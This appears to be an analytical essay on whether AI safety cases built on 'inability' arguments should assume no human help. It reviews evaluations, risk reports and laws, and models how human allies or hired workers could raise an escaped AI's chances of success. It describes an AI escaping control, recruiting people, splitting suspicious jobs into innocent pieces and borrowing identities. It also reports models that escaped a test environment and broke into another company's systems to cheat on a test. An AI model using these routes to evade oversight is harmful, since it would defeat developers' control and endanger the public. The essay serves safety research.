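# Whether AI inability claims should assume no human cooperation

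## What is an inability claim, and where do human helpers come in?

Developers of advanced AI systems sometimes argue that a system is safe to release because it is too weak to do serious damage, whatever it or its users might want. This is an inability claim. Its strength depends on how much help the system could get from people, which is easy to leave unstated. An AI that cannot pass an identity check, sign a lease or pick up a pipette may overcome these obstacles if someone does the task for it.

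Inability claims are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and railways also write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following design rules was enough to make a plant safe. It divides a safety case into four parts: objective, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments and evidence have to show that the system meets the objective. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including its assumptions. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until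 the developer shows otherwise.

### The robber who cannot walk

In a safety case, an inability argument is the argument that the AI could not cause the harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of four kinds of argument, which it compares to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail, which corresponds to a developer keeping an AI under restrictions. The robber may be someone who doesn't steal, or the head of a security firm may have vouched that the diamond is safe. The inability argument corresponds to the fourth reason, that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. Its attraction is that it doesn't depend on a guard or on the robber's good character.

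Clymer and colleagues word an inability claim as covering "any realistic deployment setting". They mean it to hold even if the AI runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

To make the argument, the developer first names an unacceptable outcome, because "the AI won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test. One outcome Clymer and colleagues use is AI systems acquiring destructive power on their own. Next, a red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists strategies that would lead to that outcome. In this example, the AI earns enough online to cover its own costs and copies itself until it has accumulated a large sum. This is a case of autonomous replication, in which an AI acquires resources, runs copies of itself and adapts to obstacles without human direction.

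Nobody wants to test that directly, so the red team picks a proxy task, a safe task chosen so that failing it implies an inability to do the dangerous one. Here the proxy is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. For an AI that steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of a more powerful model, the proxy is to spot weaknesses in a login system. For terrorists who want a bioweapon, it is to answer more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly.

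The argument is that anything able to carry out the dangerous strategy could do the proxy task, and this AI can't do the proxy task, so it can't carry out the strategy. This depends mostly on the first premise, which developers have to defend separately for every proxy. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through the case of cyberattacks, has a looser requirement, that performance on the proxy correlate with the underlying capability.

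The AI must also fail after serious attempts to draw the ability out. Repeated failures are less conclusive than a single success, because they may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or that the AI was hiding what it could do. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task and see whether it still fails. Even this can miss an AI that would have succeeded by a method the demonstrators never thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

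The usual remedy is a margin of safety, the distance between what an AI can do now and what the harm would require. Developers can estimate it by giving the AI easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how difficult a version it can complete. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had such a wide margin that no plausible improvement in tools or prompting would have made it dangerous. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, and that developers then need other arguments as well.

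### Where the people are

An inability claim covers every realistic setting, so a single realistic setting in which the AI succeeds is enough to refute it. Clymer and colleagues define the deployment setting as the environment that the system interacts with, and they list users first among the things it might include. A setting could therefore contain a credulous freelancer or a sympathetic engineer. Whether such settings are realistic is a question of fact, and the infant comparison tends to hide it. The claim that the infant can't steal the diamond "regardless of the other features of the environment" holds only if the environment contains no adult willing to carry the infant to the display case.

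In the worked example about bioweapons, a terrorist already has the harmful aim and asks a chatbot for instructions. In the two examples where the AI has the harmful aim, it works alone, and the Mechanical Turk task includes the word "autonomously". A footnote mentions that AI systems might collaborate with bad actors to build weapons of mass destruction, but none of the sample proxy tasks tests for this. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), on AIs that covertly pursue their own aims, defines inability as holding even when no human tries to stop the AI, but the definition doesn't mention humans who might help it.

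An AI that fails a proxy task alone might pass it with help. Suppose an AI can't open the Mechanical Turk account because the site wants proof of identity. Concluding that it therefore can't earn money, and so can't make copies of itself, assumes that nobody will lend it an account. An AI working alone has to manage every step of a strategy, so one impossible step stops it. An AI with a helper has to manage only the steps the helper can't or won't do, but it also has to find the helper, explain what it wants and check the result. An AI that is bad at this extra work may gain very little from help. The original test didn't measure how much help would add or how well the AI would handle the extra work.

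Human help can also weaken other steps in an inability argument. The AI Security Institute saves effort by testing only the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that an AI which can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. But which route is easiest depends on who is available to help. For an AI alone, it will probably be one that runs entirely through computers, but it might not be if a person can do laboratory work for the AI. Human help may also exceed what the margin of safety allows for. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and better supporting software, plus some further training. These improvements in the AI tend to come gradually, whereas a capable person who decides to help may supply much of what the AI lacks in an afternoon.

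*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as standing on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise, materials or authority. The AI adds some of the missing rungs, so the same model can be harmless in a novice's hands and dangerous in a well-equipped laboratory. The guide mostly considers human actors, but the comparison also applies when the AI is the actor and people supply the rungs it lacks.

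The question of helpers seems to matter most for biological and nuclear weapons, which still require materials, facilities and physical work that a person can supply. In computer security, an inability argument can fail even without human helpers. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed nowhere near escaping to an unmonitored server. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. The models did much of this without human help.

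Outside reviewers made a related complaint about a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) objects that the developer had not made clear what system the claim was about. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system, with eleven components, including the people who set the AI's tasks and those who review its work. According to the reviewers, the developer's tests covered only one of these components, the language model itself. The people in the diagram are employees, most of whom are there to keep the AI in check. Freelancers or sympathisers outside the company are even further removed from what the developer tested.

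### Three assumptions about help

A safety case's helper assumption is what it assumes about the human help available to the AI. This assumption belongs in the scope, next to the buffer for better software, and has three main versions. Suppose the robber is now an adult and wants to get into someone else's house.

Under the no-help assumption, no human assists the AI towards the harmful outcome. This is like asking whether a robber can get through a locked door using only his own skills. Taken very strictly, the assumption is odd, since people help supply almost everything that anyone can buy. It makes more sense if it allows ordinary automated purchases, such as renting a server through a website, but rules out a person carrying out a task at the AI's request.

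The next version allows for unwitting workers, who are paid for a task without knowing the purpose it serves. The robber rings a locksmith, says that he has lost his keys, and pays the bill. He gets skilled work, but only work that looks innocent, and the locksmith will stop (and perhaps call the police) once he no longer believes the story.

The most demanding version of an inability claim allows for a committed ally, a person who knowingly and persistently helps an AI pursue the AI's own aims. Such an ally is like a robber's brother who knows whose house they are breaking into and comes back with a ladder the night after the first attempt fails. The robber doesn't have to deceive him, and the brother will do things that look suspicious and can use his own judgment when the plan goes wrong.

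Some people fall between these descriptions. A clerk who takes a bribe, knows roughly what it is for and never helps again is too well informed to be an unwitting worker and not persistent enough to be an ally. The three assumptions can still be ordered by how much help they allow, because an AI with a committed ally can also hire unwitting workers, or have the ally hire them. So an inability claim that holds when the AI has an ally also holds when it has only unwitting workers, and one that holds with unwitting workers also holds with no help at all, but the reverse doesn't follow in either case.

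### Ally or misuser

A person who knowingly helps an AI do harm differs from a person who misuses an AI in who sets the harmful aim. In misuse, the person sets the aim and uses the AI as a means to it. When a person is the AI's ally, the AI sets the aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) separates misuse from misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, by which actor has bad intent. That test works well for choosing safeguards, which is the paper's purpose, but it doesn't quite pick out the ally, who may be as malicious as any terrorist. Asking who sets the aim is a better test for that. If an adult holds an infant up to a grille so that its small hand can reach a diamond, the adult is the thief and the infant is a tool. A committed ally is in the infant's position, because the ally carries out the AI's plan.

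The distinction affects what developers should measure. For misuse, they should measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over what documents, search engines and ordinary software already offer, and finds that sound experiments on it are scarce. For a human ally of the AI, developers should instead measure how much better the AI does with the person than without. Although the same person and AI might be involved in both cases, an experiment in which the human plans and the AI answers questions provides little evidence about what happens when the AI plans and the human follows instructions.

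In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person is misusing an AI or helping it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its own weights, which they count as both misuse and misalignment. A thief might steal a model, tell it to make money by any means, and be taking instructions from it a month later. Someone with a grievance might form a plan over such a long exchange with an AI that neither could say whose idea it was. One rough test is what happens when their goals conflict. A misuser switches the AI off or tries another one, whereas an ally gives way. But a conflict may never arise, or may arise too late for the test to be useful. Shah and colleagues propose handling mixed cases mainly with the safeguards for each risk, and leave any safeguards specific to the combination to future work. A safety case can also leave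 out mixed cases without anyone deciding that it should. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether human misuse combined with AI scheming was in scope in the safety case they reviewed.

Anyone who writes or reviews an inability argument faces three questions. What should the argument assume about human helpers? How does that assumption affect autonomy thresholds, the levels of independent capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards? Does any inability argument still hold if it allows for human workers or allies?

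## What do today's evaluations, safety reports and laws assume about human help?

Developers and legislators rarely state what they assume about human help, so readers have to infer it from what testers allowed, which threats a report leaves out, and how a law describes an AI acting by itself. These assumptions vary, sometimes within a single document.

### METR's twelve tasks

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is an early evaluation of autonomous replication from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was a phishing attack on a real student who had agreed to take part. The researchers were fairly confident that any agent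 able to replicate autonomously in the real world could do most or all of the tasks. The four agents completed only the easiest ones, so the researchers concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate autonomously.

The human overseers generally gave the agents no help during a run, but they did replace refusals with agreement, work around faulty tools and simulate actions that would have affected the outside world. Across 48 runs they intervened one other time, to end a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The agent tried other approaches but failed the task.

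So far this looks like the no-help assumption, but other parts of the design involve people. Because the agents often failed to open accounts with email providers and similar services, the researchers supplied account credentials for most tasks. They also gave the phishing agent a debit card. In another task, the agent had to count the dogs in a picture, and the researchers expected a successful agent to do so by finding image-recognition software or "delegating the task to humans". Their list of what a large population of AI copies might do includes "paying humans to commit crimes", along with ransomware and blackmail.

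Each of these choices makes sense by itself. If overseers solved the hard parts, the test would measure the overseers. If they had supplied no accounts, one obstacle would have hidden how well the agents handled the others. They also had to intercept messages to real people, and sometimes play those people themselves, to keep the agents from deceiving strangers. But the test is about the danger from an AI that has money and can hire people. Such an AI might pay someone a few cents to solve a CAPTCHA that would end a session in the laboratory.

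The free accounts made some tasks easier than they would be for an AI that really had no help, so the test wasn't simply unfair to the AI. The phishing run shows how hard it is to guess the net effect. The agent researched someone else with the same name as the student and used the results to personalise its email. A human helper who knew the student would have noticed the mistake at once, but one who knew nothing about the plan would probably have sent the email. The score doesn't show whether a helper would have fixed a mistake or passed it on.

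METR's threshold for autonomous replication doesn't require an AI to escape from its developer, because METR wanted the threshold to limit the risk even if someone leaked or stole the weights. METR also notes that malicious people could retrain a stolen model to bring out more of its abilities. The scenario therefore allows for a person who steals an AI, sets it running and perhaps improves it, but then won't help it with a task as small as solving a CAPTCHA.

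This probably didn't matter much in 2023, because the agents failed so widely that a little human help would hardly have been enough for them to succeed. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models. The same design becomes harder to defend as agents improve, because the remaining failures are more likely to be ones a person could fix.

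### Anthropic's exclusion

The clearest statement of a helper assumption comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which considers whether the model might use its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely. The report puts that risk at "very low but not negligible". Its argument relies heavily on monitoring and on evidence that the model has no dangerous goals, but the model's limited ability is also one of its main supports. Anthropic argues that the model can't carry out complex long-term plans, or reason without leaving a readable trace, well enough to get past the safeguards.

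The introduction excludes threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". Anthropic (2025) also excluded them in the pilot version of the report, which covered its models from the summer of 2025.

Whether this excludes human help depends on the helper. An unwitting worker, such as a freelancer who rents a server for a stranger, seems to be in scope because they intend no harm. A committed ally intends to help with something harmful, and is out of scope if their role is central. An engineer who carries the weights out of the building presumably has a central role, but someone who pays an escaped AI's server bill once may not. The introduction doesn't explain how to decide whether a role is central, and the bribed clerk could be in or out of scope.

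Anthropic then considers eight pathways to catastrophe, some of which involve people the AI has fooled. An AI that plants a weakness in Anthropic's code might give engineers an innocent explanation for the suspicious lines. An AI used in government might steer officials' decisions by choosing what they read. These engineers and officials resemble unwitting workers, although they would be doing their ordinary jobs rather than a task the AI had commissioned.

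In the pathway for escape, nobody outside the organisation helps the model. It copies its weights to an external server, sets up the software to run there, and pays for or steals more computing power. Other people appear only as possible thieves of the escaped weights. Anthropic counts it as a mitigating factor that an escaped model might well "find itself shut down for lack of funds" or because of technical errors. This effectively assumes no human help, because a supporter with money and some experience of running servers would make both problems less likely.

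Anthropic rates this factor as weak, the lowest of its three grades. It gives more weight to the model's apparent lack of any wish to escape, to internal monitoring and to the limited damage that an escaped model could do. A supporter outside the company wouldn't change the first two very much, but the damage estimate seems more vulnerable because it depends on what the model can arrange after it escapes. An ally on Anthropic's staff would be a more serious problem, because Anthropic relies on its employees to notice things such as unauthorised use of chips, and a disloyal employee who played a central role would be outside the report's scope.

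### What happened to the exclusion

Anthropic has since changed the wording more than once. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment also dated February, reuses most of the sabotage analysis. The report's introduction and its description of the threat replace the sentence about human actions with the shorter statement that the threat model "revolves around AI autonomously causing harm". This is vaguer and, if anything, stricter, since one could argue that an AI with a helper is no longer acting autonomously.

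Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, keeps that line and adds that the threat model doesn't cover "honest mistakes" or "intentional misuse". Taken literally, this excludes less than the February wording did. A committed ally isn't misusing the AI, because the AI sets the aim, so harm done with an ally would be in scope. Anthropic probably didn't have allies in mind when it shortened the phrase, and in the escape pathway the model still does everything itself. The list of mitigating factors for that pathway no longer includes the model's weak ability to fund itself, so the argument depends a little less on that weakness. Anthropic still thought that supporting itself while avoiding detection was probably near or beyond the model's limits.

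Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), has a different scope again. It covers only "naturally-emerging misalignment", which means that no person or AI gave the model its bad goal on purpose. Anthropic justified this limit by arguing that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It kept the eight pathways and raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

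This limit concerns where the model's aim came from and doesn't restrict who helps carry it out. The analysis would exclude a model that an employee secretly trained to serve him, but include one that developed a bad goal by accident and then won him over. This boundary suits the present question better than the February one because it separates misuse from an AI with a human ally. But although cases of an AI with an ally are in scope, none of the eight pathways, as Mowshowitz lists them, is about recruiting people.

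Anthropic would reply that its list of pathways needn't be complete. Both the February sabotage report and the April update make the narrower claim that these pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. Mowshowitz doubts the August version of this claim. He argues that if a developer has prepared for eight specific threats, its success against those eight is poor evidence about a threat it didn't think of. Human allies are a fair test of that objection. Within the company, monitoring might catch an AI recruiting an employee just as it would catch other suspicious behaviour. But once an AI has left, the remaining mitigations are mostly its own limitations, which a human helper would make up for.

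METR has reviewed several of these reports, so it could have objected to the exclusion of human actions. The summary of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) repeats Anthropic's claim as one about "autonomous actions". On Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model may recognise when it is being tested. The executive summary doesn't mention the exclusion. The conclusion METR endorses there concerns catastrophes "substantially enabled by" the model's misaligned actions, which could include catastrophes that a person also helped cause.

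METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the February Risk Report's claims apply to Opus 4.6 and anything weaker, and so not to Mythos Preview. This limit is useful, but it concerns only models. An equally short sentence could have stated what the claims assume about human help.

### Misuse thresholds describe their people

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is specific about the people involved when it lists the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic explains that it wants to consider the sorts of teams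 that would be realistic for actual attackers. These descriptions would also work well as assumptions about human helpers if the AI were the one with the aim.

The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage if directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently". "Deliberately" includes cases where a person gives the AI its goal, so the threshold doesn't depend on where the goal came from. It doesn't mention cases where the AI has the goal and directs a person.

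The same policy comes closest to covering human allies when it discusses automated research, where AI systems can replace whole teams of researchers or greatly speed up their work. At that level, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue separately that outside users won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, that malicious insiders won't gain much ability to cause one, and that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one autonomously. The last two arguments might not cover an insider who works for the AI, because the plan is the AI's but a human helps carry it out.

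The safeguards may deal with human help better than the arguments do. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The recommended controls on employees cover even the chief executive. If these measures work, they should hinder an insider whether the plan is his own or the AI's. Shah and colleagues had roughly this in mind when they proposed handling mixed cases with the safeguards for each risk. The measures don't protect against helpers who don't work for the company.

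### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed autonomous replication as a risk to research, with no formal threshold for triggering safeguards. It described an AI that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit enough crimes to cause severe harm. Like Anthropic's policy, it covered an AI acting on instruction as well as one acting on its own initiative. The description doesn't specify whether people may help the AI. An AI funded by donations from admirers would have acquired resources, as would one funded by stolen credit cards. In practice, this leaves the choice to whoever designs the tests. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, and the new version could easily state whether tests should assume human help.

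Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, had an autonomy threshold for an AI that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run copies on rented hardware. This fits the looser form of the no-help assumption, which allows automated purchases. The 2025 versions replaced this threshold with one based on whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. The newer threshold concerns the people an AI has to evade and doesn't address whether other people might help it.

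A safety framework shows only what a company plans to assess. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the system card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 contains no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model. If so, the card contains no assumption about whether people would help the model.

### "No meaningful human intervention"

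Laws on advanced AI tend to describe autonomy as the absence of human involvement. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve an AI that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

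That last phrase is most naturally read as requiring the absence of human control, so an AI could have plenty of human help and still meet the condition. People oversee or supervise an AI when they are in charge of it, and a courier who delivers a parcel for it or an ally who follows its instructions is not in charge. "Intervention" is more ambiguous, because a person who buys the AI a server has arguably intervened in the ordinary sense. Given the words around it, though, it more naturally means intervention that could have changed or stopped what the AI was doing.

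New York's RAISE Act supports this reading, at least as the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill covered an AI that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, including soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime. Soliciting a crime means getting someone else to commit it, so much of that clause would be pointless if another person's mere involvement counted as intervention. The bill also held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by an intervening human only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was a foreseeable and preventable consequence of those activities. If a developer's AI recruited people, the developer's responsibility would then depend largely on whether the recruitment was foreseeable.

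The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text is better evidence of what legislators intended than of what developers must now do. The clause on evading control in California's law doesn't mention human involvement, so it applies equally if an employee helps the model. According to Anthropic's policy, the company addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports needn't follow the law's wording.

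### A red line with two conditions

In a statement from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This turns an inability claim into a rule, under which AI systems should depend on people to copy or improve themselves.

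The statement requires both explicit approval and assistance, so an AI that can copy itself alone crosses the line. An AI that can do so by hiring a freelancer to set up a server, without saying what the server is for, also crosses it, because it has assistance but not explicit approval. An ally who knows what the AI is doing provides both. Under a literal reading, an AI that can copy itself only with the help of a disloyal engineer, or of an enthusiast who downloaded the weights, does not cross the line.

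The scientists can't have wanted that result. They presumably meant approval by someone with the authority to give it, and adding "authorised" would exclude the disloyal engineer. It would do less about the enthusiast, who may be entitled to run a model that its developer has published. Even with that change, an AI's need for human help provides less protection than it seems to, because that need is reassuring only if willing people are hard to find.

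### The case between the two analyses

These documents treat misuse and autonomy separately. Analyses of misuse cover what an AI would add to the efforts of a person with a harmful aim, while analyses of autonomy usually cover what an AI with a harmful aim could do by itself. This division leaves out an AI that has both its own harmful aim and human help. Anthropic's February Risk Report makes the same division when it discusses automated research, whose results might be dangerous "under human control" or in combination with an AI's own dangerous goals.

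Suppose an escaped AI persuades a trained biologist to make a pathogen. The February sabotage report would exclude this case because the biologist's actions are intentional, harmful and central. The weapons sections of Anthropic's Risk Report cover skilled people, including expert-backed teams, but as threat actors who use the AI. This biologist might never have thought of making a weapon before the AI contacted her. An estimate based on how many people already want such weapons would leave her out, even if it measured the AI's technical advice carefully.

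Misuse tests provide some evidence about what an AI could do with the biologist's help. If skilled people can't make a weapon with a fully cooperative AI, the same people may also be unable to make it when the AI is in charge. This is especially plausible for weapons, because the laboratory work is much the same whoever had the idea. Anthropic runs its tests of dangerous capabilities on versions of its models trained to refuse less often, which removes one difference between an AI that is helping and an AI pursuing its own plan. But the inference only works if the tests let people and AI divide the work in whatever way suits them best. A question-and-answer test doesn't do that, and it also doesn't measure whether the AI could keep the biologist loyal over several months.

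An AI and a person can be dangerous together even if a developer has correctly found that each poses little risk alone. The AI may fail alone because it lacks hands, money or a legal identity, and the person because they lack knowledge or patience, but each may be able to supply what the other lacks.

None of these evaluations, reports or laws directly tests the case of an AI with a human ally, though several touch on it. METR's 2023 paper lists paying people to commit crimes among the later dangers. California's clause on evading control would cover an AI with an ally, and Anthropic's planned logs might expose an ally inside the company. Shah and colleagues' weight-smuggling example is the clearest description of the case, but they offer it as an illustration and did not measure it.

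## How much can a little human help change what an AI achieves?

Evaluations and laws largely ignore AI systems with human helpers, which may not matter. If helpers would add little to what an AI can do alone, a test without them is good enough. How much they would add depends mainly on where the AI's plan is likely to fail.

### Two plans

If every step of a plan has to work, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the plan's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. Engineers use the same rule to estimate the reliability of a machine whose parts all have to work.

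In plan A, an AI that has escaped from its developer tries to support itself by selling software. It has to write a program (with a 0.9 chance of success), build a website (0.9), find customers (0.8), open a business bank account (0.02) and install computers in a rented room (0.05). The numbers in this example and the next are fictional. Multiplying these probabilities, the AI has about a 0.06% chance of success alone. If people do the last two steps, with a 0.8 chance of success at each, the plan succeeds about 41% of the time, 640 times as often. Help with only one of the two raises the chance much less. If someone opens the account but nobody installs the computers, the plan succeeds less than 3% of the time.

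Plan B, which might be moving a large, badly documented computer system to new servers piece by piece, has twenty steps, and the AI has a 0.7 chance of succeeding at each. Alone, it completes the plan about 0.08% of the time. If helpers do two of the steps with a 0.8 chance of success at each, that rises to about 0.10%, or to 0.16% if they never fail. Even a separate helper for each of the twenty steps, at 0.8 each, would raise it to only about 1%. The AI would do much better with an ally who follows the whole project and catches its mistakes. If the ally raises the chance of success at every step to 0.95, the plan succeeds about 36% of the time.

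How much a little human help matters depends on how the AI's weakness is distributed across the steps of a plan. If the weakness lies in a couple of steps that people find easy, a little help makes a large difference. If it is spread evenly over many steps, the AI needs someone who can improve its work throughout, and a little help has almost no effect. A test that records only whether the AI finished would give the two plans nearly the same score.

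Such a test can also miss progress. Suppose an early version of the AI completes each of plan A's first three steps only half the time. It would succeed at the whole plan about 0.01% of the time alone and 8% of the time with the two helpers. A later version that completes each of those steps 98% of the time would still succeed less than 0.1% of the time alone, but about 60% of the time with the helpers. Economists know this effect from the O-ring model, studied by Michael Kremer in 1993, in which the failure of any one step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's observation that when automation makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. By the same logic, a human helper becomes more useful to an AI as the AI improves at the other steps.

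Some evidence suggests that ordinary work often looks like plan A. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had AI models judge how much of various occupations' tasks an agent could do. The models concluded that agents could do substantial parts of many tasks but finish very few without a human step. These are the models' opinions, not test results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) broke questions into parts and sent people only the parts on which the AI's confidence was below 80%. People received 49% of the parts for questions that required looking up several facts, but only 0.5% for questions about long stories. So the need for help can vary a great deal even among question-answering tasks.

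Ord's model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) is closer to plan B. He suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute that a task would take a person, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that success rates at different task lengths can't show this. If some tasks are riskier than others, the risky ones fail early and the safer ones survive, so the risk can appear to fall in the combined figures even when it is constant within each task. Researchers have to record what happens at individual steps to find out where agents fail.

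### What the arithmetic leaves out

The simplest factor this calculation omits is that an AI may be able to try again. If it can tell when a step in plan B has failed, and the failure does no lasting damage, a second attempt raises each step's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.91 and the plan's from 0.08% to 15%. A third attempt raises the plan's chance to about 58%, which is higher than with the ally. An AI that checks its own work well therefore needs an ally less, and an inability argument that relies on many small weaknesses could be wrong even if no human helps. Retrying helps plan A much less. A second attempt at every step still leaves its chance below 0.4%, and even that is too high, because a bank that turned the AI away for having no passport will presumably do so again.

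Real agents' repeated attempts at a task also tend to end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's tests in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Another attempt is therefore less useful than it would be if attempts were independent, and a person who would approach the problem differently is more useful.

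Failures at different steps of one plan can be connected too. Suppose the AI is equally likely to understand plan B's computer system well, which gives it a 0.9 chance of success at every step, or badly, which gives it a 0.5 chance. The average chance per step is still 0.7, but the AI now succeeds alone about 6% of the time. The ally who raises every step to 0.95 makes success only six times as likely, instead of about 450 times. Treating the steps as independent can therefore make a lone AI look weaker than it is and exaggerate what an ally would add.

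The chance of success at each step may also depend on how long the plan is. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same. This seems to have been mainly because the longer tasks gave the models longer lists to work through. If so, giving part of a job to a person might also improve the AI's work on the rest, provided it left the AI with less to keep track of.

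But helpers take effort to find, brief and check. Suppose the AI has a 0.7 chance of doing all this properly for each helper. Plan A with two helpers then succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 41%, which is still far better than 0.06%. In plan B, using the two helpers now lowers the chance of success from 0.08% to 0.05%, because their steps succeed less often than if the AI had done them itself.

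The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. The gains depend on whether the steps that suit AI are next to each other. When a step falls within a run of AI steps, the firm may give it to the AI even though a person would do it better. Plan A is convenient because its two human steps come together at the end. If an AI needed a person at every other step, it would have to keep explaining what had been done so far.

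Finally, the 0.8 allows for a helper who tries and fails, but not for one who does the job wrong and reports success, or one who goes to the police. A report to the police can end the plan and make a second attempt harder. This risk probably grows with the number of helpers, and an AI acting alone doesn't face it in the same form.

### What people can supply

People can provide at least five things that an AI may lack: a body, a legal identity, specialist skill, correction of its errors, and access to places or organisations. An unwitting worker can provide some of each. An AI needs a committed ally when the work would reveal its purpose, or when the helper must know the purpose to do it well.

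Physical help is the easiest kind to hire. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper about agents that hire people through online platforms, points out that such an agent gains the physical abilities of whoever it hires, including driving cars and moving objects. A courier doesn't need to know why a parcel has to cross town, but someone asked by a stranger to grow bacteria in a garage will probably want to know more. The AI might divide a suspicious job into innocent-looking pieces, but each piece would then need its own instructions and perhaps its own worker.

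Legal identity is harder for an AI to borrow, because the person who lends it remains responsible for what happens afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that an agent can buy "identity-dependent access" and so get round the technical limits of the system it runs on. A worker might pass a single identity check for a fee without asking what it was for. A bank account or a lease can require longer involvement, since the bank may call months later about a payment. Someone who keeps answering such calls is either knowingly helping the AI or not asking what the account is for.

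Unwitting workers can supply specialist skill if the job resembles ordinary professional work. An accountant can prepare a company's tax return, and an engineer can design a cooling system, without knowing that the client is an AI. Some skills are harder to obtain this way because the knowledge that makes a specialist useful also lets her recognise what she is making. A virologist, for example, is much more likely than a courier to recognise that an order is dangerous.

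Workers and allies probably differ most in how well they can correct errors, which is the help plan B needs. A freelancer can fix a program that crashes without knowing what it is for, but he can't tell the AI that it has written the wrong program, because he doesn't know the plan. An ally who knows the aim can catch that sort of mistake, and can also suggest giving up on an approach that isn't working.

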